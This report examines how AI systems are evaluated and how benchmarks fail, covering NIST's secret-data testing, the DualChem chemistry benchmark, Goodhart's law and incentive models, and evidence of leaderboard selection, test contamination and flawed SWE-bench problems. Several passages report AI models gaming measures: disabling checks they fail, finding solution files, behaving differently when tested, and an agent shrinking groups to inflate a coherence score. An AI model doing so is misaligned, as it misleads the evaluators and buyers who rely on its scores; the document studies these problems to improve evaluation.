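NIST warns in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* that performance on its tasks "should not be expected to be similar to new data and tasks". It hopes eventually to have many more datasets, when "some generalization of results might be possible in some circumstances". Under its road map, the number of tasks would grow to hundreds over four phases with no fixed dates.

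NIST would first have to put the scores on a common scale, because a squared error can't be meaningfully averaged with a penalty for false alarms. If a model's scores then varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100, the standard error of its average would be about 12 points for three randomly chosen tasks and about 1 point for 300. With 300 tasks, NIST could therefore compare models' overall averages quite precisely.

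But a buyer usually wants to know how a model will do on one new task. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the plausible range for that task would extend about 40 points on either side of the average, no matter how many tasks NIST had tested. Testing more tasks would help this buyer if some resembled the buyer's own, or if the results showed clear patterns. For example, models that read one kind of scientific diagram well might also read other kinds well.

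The tasks will also be unrepresentative of useful work. NIST plans to choose early data providers partly by how easily it can add their tests, which is sensible for a new programme but favours tasks with tidy data and clear answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has members from nine countries and the European Union. Its guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, warns that automatic grading can lead evaluators to test abilities that a machine can easily score instead of the ones they care about.

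### What keeping the data secret achieves

Sequestering the data prevents models from seeing the questions and answers during training. It also lets NIST use data that the owner would never publish. NIST treats the data and models it receives as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not classified.

A developer can still prepare for the task, because NIST publishes a full description of it. A company could train a model on thousands of charge stability diagrams it generated itself. If the model then reads real diagrams better, laboratories benefit and the score fairly measures performance on that task. But the score would be weaker evidence that the model can interpret unfamiliar scientific images. Repeated submissions can also reveal something about secret data, so NIST limits them in its face recognition tests.

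Test questions are harder to keep secret from a developer that also runs the model. NIST runs face recognition software on its own computers, but many of the most capable language models are available only through their developers' servers, so anyone who sends a test question there reveals it to the company. Either the company has to hand over a valuable model or the evaluator has to trust the company with the questions. CAISI is working with the non-profit OpenMined on software that would avoid this choice, and NIST describes it as meeting the security requirements of both AI developers and data owners.

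Outsiders also find it harder to spot mistakes in a secret test. NIST reports that four experts checked the quantum dot labels, and for the genome images it relies on earlier validation of the method and an expert's spot checks. Those are reasonable precautions, but outside researchers cannot check the labels themselves.

Secrecy also loses two of the benefits Liberman saw in the older shared tests, wider access to research and faster communication. TREC's participants could study the documents their systems had missed, whereas an AITE participant that receives only a score may not learn why its model failed. This matters more to a university group than to a large company with plenty of its own data.

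Some problems affect both secret and public tests. NAAIMES warns that models may find solution files left in the test environment or disable checks they are failing. Models may also behave differently when something in the questions suggests that they are being tested. This can affect the result even if a model's output never mentions being tested, and researchers do not yet have a good way to measure the effect in such cases.

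Evaluators can also overfit a test by trying many prompts and reporting the best score. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and advises evaluators to choose prompts on one set of questions and report results on another. As a starting point, it suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the questions for the final result, which would be 40 to 59 questions on a 198-question test. With 50 questions, a score of 85% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, twice the margin for the full test. The advice is sound, but evaluators who follow it need much larger tests to get precise results.

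### Chemistry questions and human uplift

CAISI, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence this autumn, works more directly on security risks. In October 2026 the data and testing company Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, whereas earlier benchmarks had concentrated on openly harmful requests. Experts compiled the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them.

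The approximately 30 models Scale tested generally answered around 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was differed significantly from the experts' ratings. Even when a model identified that a question might be dual-use, it usually answered anyway. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when they identified high risk and little benefit, but found no such relationship.

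This last finding is probably more useful than the accuracy figures because it gives developers a specific fault to work on, which is that a model's judgement of risk hardly affects whether it answers. A score of 67%, however, would please a chemical company that wants an assistant and might worry a security official. The score is not enough to determine whether the model is too dangerous to release, because that also depends on who can use it and what they could have done without it.

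Sehwag said the aim was partly to study how much "uplift" a novice could get from a model, meaning help beyond what the person already knows. Accuracy is only indirect evidence of uplift. A correct answer gives little uplift if a novice could find it with a search engine or cannot carry out the steps. Suppose 50% of novices complete a harmless laboratory procedure with a search engine, 52% with model A and 65% with model B. The uplift is 2 percentage points for A and 15 for B. Model A may still score higher on chemistry questions if B helps more because it explains its answers more clearly.

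CAISI's November draft, NIST SP 2400-801, is about measuring uplift. A regulator that used DualChem to decide which models to put through an uplift study would miss a model that scores poorly on the questions but coaches novices well. Occasional uplift studies of low-scoring models would show how often that happens.

DualChem's data is also secret. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, argued that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. He added that Scale could build similar tests in any domain the government wanted. He is right about the risk of overfitting, but Scale has a commercial interest in governments buying more tests.

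### Assessments built for one organisation

A hospital that wants software to summarise patients' notes will not find that task in AITE or DualChem. NIST's draft AI 200-2 offers a way to build a custom assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon after "test, evaluation, verification and validation". ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method that starts from the organisation's objectives. The organisation then puts AI systems through a set of events whose results help it measure the qualities it is interested in. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October.

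The hospital might test whether summaries omit allergies, how long doctors take to correct the summaries and whether the software handles badly scanned letters. The results would be much more relevant to its purchase than a quantum dot score. But a second hospital with different patients and events could not directly compare its results with the first hospital's. Small organisations may also lack the staff to design a good test, whereas AITE does most of the work for its data providers. The two designs could complement each other if several hospitals agreed on a common event and gave NIST secret data for it.

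France's LNE offers a different service. Since 2021 it has certified the processes that companies use to design, develop, evaluate and maintain AI systems. A hospital can learn from such a certificate that a supplier tests its products in an orderly way, but not how many allergies the software will omit. To find that out, it would still have to run a test or ask for the supplier's results.

### Small institutes and large companies

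NPL admits that metrology institutes have trouble keeping up with AI. Their emphasis on thoroughness makes it hard to develop things quickly, and they have less money and fewer staff than the big technology companies, so NPL thinks trying to compete with them would be unwise. It also doubts that most institutes have in-house expertise in the social effects of AI, and recommends that they find partners for that work.

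AITE's first results show the delay. Its example model came out in autumn 2025, NIST recorded the results in May 2026, and the programme opened in July. Such results may arrive too late for a buyer choosing among current models. But much of the delay comes from building a test. NIST can test later models on the same data far more quickly, especially if it fully automates the process, as it aims to. The design also suits a small institute, because data providers supply expertise in their fields and developers supply the models.

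NPL's new Centre for AI Measurement concentrates on methods. NPL announced in January 2026 that it would lead the centre, which is a central part of the British government's AI Assurance Innovation Fund. The centre will help companies develop and pilot tools for checking AI systems, and will also do its own research. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists two talks on measurement protocols in the programme for the opening on 10 November, one of them by James Adams, who works on NPL's face recognition tests for policing. Companies that make testing tools can already seek the centre's support, but its work does not yet give buyers much help in comparing two language models.

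### Public scores and unpublished tests

Independent tests are valuable partly because developers otherwise choose what to report. CAISI runs such tests, and in May 2026 the US Commerce Department, which includes NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for the centre to evaluate their models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* therefore overstates the problem when it argues that safety claims about AI "still rely entirely" on tests that companies run themselves or commission from vendors they select.

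Much of the government's testing remains out of public view, however. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released its voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, which was finalised in August. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration later declined to give the non-profit Protect Democracy Project key documents about the framework, despite an agreement that followed a freedom of information lawsuit.

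By early November, CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its staff were reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence. The centre released its draft guidance on testing for uplift later that month, but this does not replace published test results.

There are good reasons to withhold some of this material, since a detailed report on how a model helped someone make a toxic chemical could help an attacker. But AITE keeps its images secret while publishing the task, the scoring formula and the results. Evaluators could often do something similar with security tests, withholding the questions and answers but explaining what the test measures and how they reached their conclusion. Without at least that explanation, a confidential test may help the officials who see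 it, but buyers and the public must still rely mostly on what companies choose to report.

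## Why effort moves towards what is measured

A published score can inform buyers, but it also gives developers a reason to raise it. They can do this by making a better product, or by shifting effort away from whatever the test leaves out. Social scientists studied this problem in banks, schools and police forces long before it arose in AI.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, for example with or without savings deposits, and each country tended to choose the measure that had followed national income most closely. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown was worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart (1975) remarked in *Problems of monetary management* that any "observed statistical regularity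 will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart later called his original remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. People who quote the law usually leave out his other point, that officials who set a target want to show they have met it and so may overlook manipulation that lets them claim success.

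The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social statistics, in versions that go back to 1969. Campbell's law states that the more people use a number to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more its use distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, schools in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to how much pupils' test scores improved, and the contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. The scores no longer measured what pupils knew, and the pupils had spent their lessons memorising answers. Campbell still thought such tests could be valuable where teachers aimed at general competence.

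The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is stronger than Goodhart's "will tend to", and as a universal rule it is false. Speech researchers aimed for a low word error rate for years, and their systems made fewer mistakes on new recordings. It is more useful to ask when and why a target stops working.

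### Four ways a score can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguishes four kinds.

In the first, which they call regressional, choosing the highest score also means choosing good luck. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of an AI model, each of which would solve 85% of maths problems in the long run. On the 198-question test discussed earlier, the top version will typically score about 90% if luck affects each version separately, then fall back to 85% on new problems. The advertised figure is too high even though nobody has cheated, but the developer has lost nothing by choosing that version. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes this kind as apparently the easiest to beat, because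 a statistician can estimate how much of a top score is luck. The developer can also retest the winner on new questions.

Extremal failure occurs when a relationship that holds over the usual range breaks down at extreme values. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that ran experiments to improve a system for sorting items into a hierarchy of groups. One of its measures was coherence, roughly how well the items in a group belong together. The agent found that it could raise coherence by making the groups smaller, until the deepest levels of the hierarchy consisted of single-item groups, which were perfectly coherent but useless. Coherence might still be a fair way to compare two systems with similar numbers of groups.

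A causal failure occurs when the measure and the goal are correlated only because something else affects both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model, which scores another AI model's answers during training, may learn to score longer answers higher. Training on those scores then produces longer answers that are no better. Even a slight increase in length fails to improve the answers, whereas extremal failure appears only when someone pushes the measure far enough.

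In the last kind, called adversarial, an agent whose goals differ from the evaluator's manipulates the measure. The 2022 paper describes this as unlikely in its own experiments, because the AI models were not powerful enough, but warns that later ones might be. By 2026 the NAAIMES network was advising evaluators that models may disable checks they are failing. Developers can also game a test, for instance by entering many versions of a model in a leaderboard and publishing only the best result. Some car makers did something similar when they designed engines to run cleanly only during emissions tests.

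*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category and that the original law does not seem to be about selection on luck. The second objection is fair. In Goodhart's case the relationship broke down, whereas choosing a winner among the 20 versions leaves the score as informative as it was before. This matters in practice because fresh questions correct for luck but don't correct for a grader that rewards long answers.

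### How large can the error get?

Most measures differ a little from the goal, often without harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends on the tail of its discrepancy from the goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure further does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

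Rare scoring errors matter more when a developer tests more candidates. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 has a flaw that makes it score far above every sound candidate. A developer who tests ten candidates and keeps the best has about a 1% chance of choosing a flawed one. With 10,000 candidates, the developer is almost certain to choose a flawed one. The same test would have looked reliable to anyone who checked it on a small sample.

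*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes a related distinction between an error that is small on tested examples and an error with a known limit across every possible option. If a score is never more than 3 points from the truth, the top scorer can be at most 6 points worse than the best option. If the score has only been within 3 points on the AI models tested so far, nobody can guarantee that limit for a model that a developer has optimised much harder.

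*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small, fixed error in a reward can lead to completely wrong behaviour. Imagine an AI agent that earns 100 points for reaching a goal but then needs 1,000 steps to get back to where it can try again. By mistake, the reward also gives 5 points for every step the agent spends at the stage just before the goal. Reaching the goal repeatedly earns about 0.1 points a step and waiting next to it earns 5, so an agent that maximises its average reward will wait there indefinitely.

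### A developer with two kinds of work

A score can do harm even when it is perfectly accurate, because people have limited time. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) begin *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* with the debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in order to drill the basic skills in the test. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's mathematical model, either side can be right.

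In a simple version for AI, a developer puts effort *t₁* into measured performance and effort *t₂* into safety work that nobody measures. Each unit of effort brings a reward, *w₁* for measured performance and *w₂* for safety work. *w₁* might come from customers who buy the product with the highest score. *w₂* cannot be a bonus for good results, since nobody measures them, so it stands for other motives such as engineers' own concern about harm. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly assume that teachers will teach some thinking skills without extra pay.

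Effort also has a cost:

$$\text{cost} = \tfrac{1}{2}(t_1^2 + t_2^2) + k\,t_1 t_2$$

Because of the squares, each additional unit of work costs more than the one before. The number *k*, between −1 and 1, describes how one kind of work affects the cost of the other. If *k* is positive, the two kinds of work compete, perhaps for the same engineers and computing time. If it is negative, they help each other. For example, a tool that finds errors in training data might raise scores and also remove harmful material.

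The developer does more of each kind of work until the cost of one more unit equals its reward:

$$w_1 = t_1 + k\,t_2 \qquad\qquad w_2 = t_2 + k\,t_1$$

Solving the two equations gives:

$$t_1 = \frac{w_1 - k\,w_2}{1-k^2} \qquad\qquad t_2 = \frac{w_2 - k\,w_1}{1-k^2}$$

The table keeps the reward for safety at 1 and doubles the reward for measured performance.

| How the two kinds of work interact | Reward for measured performance (*w₁*) | Effort on measured performance (*t₁*) | Effort on safety (*t₂*) |
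|---|---|---|---|
| They compete (*k* = 0.5) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| No effect on each other (*k* = 0) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| They help each other (*k* = −0.5) | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| | 2 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

When the two kinds of work compete, doubling the reward for performance ends the safety work altogether. The developer cares about safety as much as before, but each hour spent on it now means giving up more reward for performance. If the two kinds of work instead help each other, the same doubling increases safety work by a third.

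The effect of a benchmark on safety therefore depends largely on *k*, which has to be estimated from evidence about how developers work. It probably varies between kinds of safety work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably may also raise its scores, whereas a month of testing for misuse before release mostly delays the product.

Even if buyers value a capable model more when it is also safe, their preference changes the developer's choice only if the developer earns more by satisfying it, which is difficult when buyers can't tell which product is safer. Similarly, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's equations, the best reward depends on whether the tasks interact in the worker's costs, but not on whether they interact in their value to the employer.

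### When weak rewards work better

Suppose a sponsor, such as a government agency that funds research, can choose *w₁*. One more unit of measured performance is worth *b₁* to the sponsor, and one more unit of safety is worth *b₂*. By the equations above, each unit of performance that a higher reward brings costs *k* units of safety. If the score is free of random error, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward becomes:

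$$w_1 = b_1 - k\,b_2$$

With *k* = 0.5 and both kinds of work worth 2 to the sponsor, the best reward is 1, and the developer divides its effort equally, as the table shows. A sponsor who paid the full value of 2 would get no safety work. If safety were worth 3, the formula would give a reward of 0.5, which is too low to produce any measured work, so the sponsor might as well offer nothing for the score. With *k* = −0.5, the sponsor should pay more for performance than it is worth, because the payment also increases safety work.

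If the developer dislikes risk, random error in the score is a reason to reduce the reward further, because the error would make part of the developer's income depend on luck.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case where any reward for the measured task does harm. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time but can't easily measure care and attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The builder finds an hour of either equally tiring, so the two tasks compete as strongly as possible (*k* = 1). A bonus for speed would make the builder focus entirely on speed. If the builder will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed fee, the homeowner does best to pay only that fee.

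This helps to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when an employer could measure part of the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of fast-food chains, where franchise holders kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of very similar company-owned stores typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Franchise holders also profit from the long-term value of the business, so they have a reason to look after it, whereas a salaried manager on a large sales bonus might neglect it. The pattern fits the model, but it is only indirect evidence about AI companies because it concerns pay in restaurants.

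The advice is also harder to follow in AI, because no single sponsor sets the reward. NIST can decide how to publish a score but not how many customers a high score attracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest restricting the competing activity or giving the work that is hard to measure to different people. An AI company could have a safety team whose pay and promotion don't depend on benchmarks. That would stop individual engineers from neglecting safety for the sake of a score, but if the safety team needs the same computers as the other engineers in the weeks before a release, managers would still have to choose between safety and scores when they allocate them.

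### Optimising an incomplete objective

The developer in the multitask model still cares somewhat about what nobody measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a more extreme case, in which an AI system pursues only its stated objective.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is their sum. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designer puts only those two in the objective. The system starts with a simple ranking, such as newest first, which is good for diversity and well-being. The figures below show one way the four values could change if none can fall below zero.

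| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Stated objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Partway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system does what the designer hoped, and total value rises. After the midpoint the stated objective keeps improving, but total value falls and ends below where it began. A designer who watched only the objective would see steady progress throughout.

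As long as any diversity is left, the system can remove a little and use the freed attention to raise revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum.

Their main theorem goes further. Name any level of total value, however low, and optimisation will eventually push the total below it. This requires several assumptions:

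- People want more of every attribute, and all the attributes draw on the same limited resources.
- The objective omits at least one attribute, never changes, and always rewards more of the attributes it includes.
- The system pushes the objective as far as it can go.
- A large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. This is usually true when each attribute matters less the more of it people already have.
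- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do the damage.

The last assumption fails in the table because nothing can fall below zero, so the loss stops at 14.1. An enforceable legal minimum for safety could limit the loss in the same way. The theorem also doesn't cover work that improves measured and unmeasured qualities together, because it assumes that every attribute uses resources the others need. It describes only where optimisation ends, so a designer who stopped partway would be better off. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several papers that, for this reason, propose limiting how hard a system optimises.

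Revising the objective while the system runs can also help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that total value will keep rising if the objective always includes the attributes that matter most at the time, the system wastes nothing, and it changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise the objective. If the system might be wasteful, this can't be guaranteed, and in the worst case the best instruction is to switch it off at once.

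Evaluators do something similar when they replace old tests, as NIST did when it moved its speech recognition tests from newspaper text read aloud to broadcast news. But to choose the right replacement, somebody has to notice which qualities have got worse, and those are likely to be the ones nobody was measuring.

AI companies also do not optimise as single-mindedly as the theorem assumes. Customers complain, employees resign and journalists investigate, any of which can bring a quality that the measure omits back to a company's attention. The theorem is best read as describing what happens if those pressures are absent or too slow.

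### Is an imperfect measure better than none?

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that every measure leaves something out, and that without shared tests, funders and buyers would go back to relying on staged demonstrations and senior people's opinions.

The multitask model often supports this reply. Strengthening the reward for the score is worthwhile until the reward reaches *b₁* − *k*·*b₂*. If the two kinds of work help each other, that limit is higher than the full value of the measured performance. Total value also rose in the first half of the content example. These results are reasons to limit how much depends on a single measure, rather than to abolish measures, especially when the unmeasured work is valuable and competes for the same resources.

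Another option is to use several measures. Campbell assumed that this would reduce the problem even if each measure was imperfect, though he noted that at least one earlier critic doubted it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) reports that systems tuned to a single ranking measure have sometimes done worse on outcomes for users. For search engines whose developers use an AI model to judge relevance, it recommends combining several measures with relevance judgements by people.

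In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, after the agent had produced its useless hierarchy, the researchers limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability. In 15 runs with more than 150 rounds of experiments, the agent never met all three criteria for a usable result at once. The researchers concluded that the criteria themselves conflicted. The extra measures couldn't remove that conflict, but if the researchers had measured only coherence, they might have mistaken the agent's result for a success.

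Measuring the neglected work may help more than weakening the reward for performance. With *k* = 0.5 and a performance reward of 2, the developer in the earlier table did no safety work. If buyers could recognise safety and rewarded it as much as performance, the developer would put 1.33 units into each. But any safety test covers only part of safety, so the developer would face the same choice between the part the test covers and the rest.

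## Evidence that AI developers optimise for test scores

Developers can compete hard on a test without making its scores misleading, as the history of speech recognition shows. Evidence that developers aim at a score therefore does not by itself show that the score has stopped tracking ability. Most of the studies below examine whether scores still track ability, usually by checking a published score against a new measurement that developers could not have prepared for.

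### The best of 27 private variants

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard, begun in 2023, that ranks language models by votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The operators, LMArena, turn the votes into scores on a scale like that of chess ratings, where the expected share of votes for model A against model B is:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\text{score}_B - \text{score}_A)/400}}$$

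A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 10 points about 51%. Willison (2025) observed in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were by then judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million Chatbot Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also sampled contests between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models, and found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten from Google and none from university laboratories. A developer could test many variants this way and publish the score of only one.

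If all 27 variants were equally good, their scores would still differ, because each depends on a limited number of votes. A single score has a 2% chance of landing more than two standard deviations above its true value, but with 27 scores there is a 46% chance that at least one will. On average, the highest of the 27 is about two standard deviations too high.

The number of points a developer gains by testing several versions of a model and reporting the best score depends on the noise in each score. LMArena and Singh and colleagues disagree about the size of this gain, and their figures imply different amounts of noise. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored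 1052 and 1069, with margins of about 21 points either way. If those are 95% margins, the standard deviation was about 11 points.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected lift, in standard deviations | Lift if the noise is 5 points | Lift if the noise is 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 11 | 25 |

Even a 22-point gain would give a model only about 53% of the votes against a model it had previously equalled. But scores on the leaderboard were so close together that four other models ranked between two identical copies of one model.

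Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect and found larger gains. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in their main text. LMArena objected that the simulation's result depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. This is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect, but not that it exists.

Real variants also differ in quality. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models scored between them. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. If voters really do prefer one version, choosing it does not inflate the score, but the developer has still let Arena voters decide which model to release.

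The part of a lead that is due to luck shrinks as new votes arrive. A variant that starts 10 points too high after 3,000 votes will be about 5 points too high after another 3,000, because the early votes still count. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every result permanently, as NIST plans to do in AITE, and to limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time.

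Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. But both sides agree that developers test several models before release and that picking the top score introduces some bias.

### Training on the leaderboard's prompts

Each contest also gives developers a prompt they can learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data. Old prompts are useful because people ask similar things each month. For example, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

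The team tested how much training on Arena data could help by training three copies of a small language model that differed only in the share of training examples from the Arena. They ran the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, and another AI model judged whether each answer beat Llama 3.1 8B's. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

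| Share of training examples from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were highly specific to the Arena. The evidence for this is weak, because MMLU mostly tests knowledge, which a short period of extra training is unlikely to add. The models may also have become better at answering the kind of question people ask chatbots.

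LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has no human voters. ArenaHard's rankings of existing models correlate closely with the Arena's (98.6%), but the correlation may not hold for a model trained to do well on Arena prompts. The experiment makes it plausible that Arena data would help a developer rank higher on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues think it likely that companies use the data this way, but they infer this from how much is at stake.

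### When test questions reach the training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include published test questions. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that take shortcuts, notes that a search for exact matches will miss paraphrased questions.

One way to detect contamination is to write a new test that closely resembles the old one. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, the benchmark of primary-school word problems. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI. The team checked that the two sets were equally hard. Given four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.

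Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Phi and Mistral models of nearly all sizes showed a drop, and several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did much worse. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The relationship was moderate, so memorisation probably explains only part of the drop.

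Even the worst-affected models could solve new problems. Phi-2's score dropped 6%, but it still got more than half of the new problems right. The most capable models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models reason well enough to solve the problems without remembered answers, or that their developers were more careful about contamination. The test may instead have been too easy to reveal contamination. The best models scored over 95% on GSM8K, and if a model could solve 94% of the problems without having seen them, seeing them would raise its score only slightly.

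### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

More recent evidence comes from software engineering. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, writes a fix, and succeeds if the corrected code passes tests the model has not seen. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after engineers removed problems they considered unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) connects the benchmark with the company's assessments of risk from models that can act on their own. Scores on it became a standard figure in announcements of new models.

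OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). For one problem, the tests would accept a fix only if it contained a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem description.

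Those 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark, so a model that could not guess such details would struggle to score above about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month gain. The previous leader may have solved some of them too, so the gain could still be real.

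OpenAI then looked for signs that models had seen the problems before. It had GPT-5 question three models over 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out what they remembered. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the details of particular fixes. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases.

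All three models had clearly seen some of the material. But OpenAI published examples rather than the share of problems affected, so nobody can calculate how many points contamination added to their scores. The published evidence therefore doesn't fully support OpenAI's conclusion that improvements increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. The audit also doesn't show that anyone cheated. The fixes were public code, which developers commonly use for training, and a programmer who knew these projects well might remember some of them too.

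Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination.

Some developers now check their training material for test questions before they use it. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes how a team compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and text with similar meaning. Such a check can find reused questions, but it does not stop a developer from training a model on thousands of new questions of the same type.

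### Practising the type of question

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" to mean training a model on the kind of task a benchmark tests. They do not regard it as misconduct, since developers are supposed to make models good at useful tasks. But it makes models harder to compare, because one may have been trained on such tasks much more than another.

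The team compared 56 language models from before and after November 2023 on MMLU and GSM8K. Newer models often use more computing power, so the team fitted an equation that separates the two effects:

$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha \cdot \max(0,\ \log C - c) + \theta N + r$$

*C* is the computing power used in the main stage of training, *r* is the score expected from guessing, and *c* is the computing power at which a model starts to score above *r*. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the advantage of newer models after allowing for computing power. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

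The researchers then trained every model on the same extra data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to about half a point on each test. Accuracy still rose with computing power, so the models had not all reached the maximum score.

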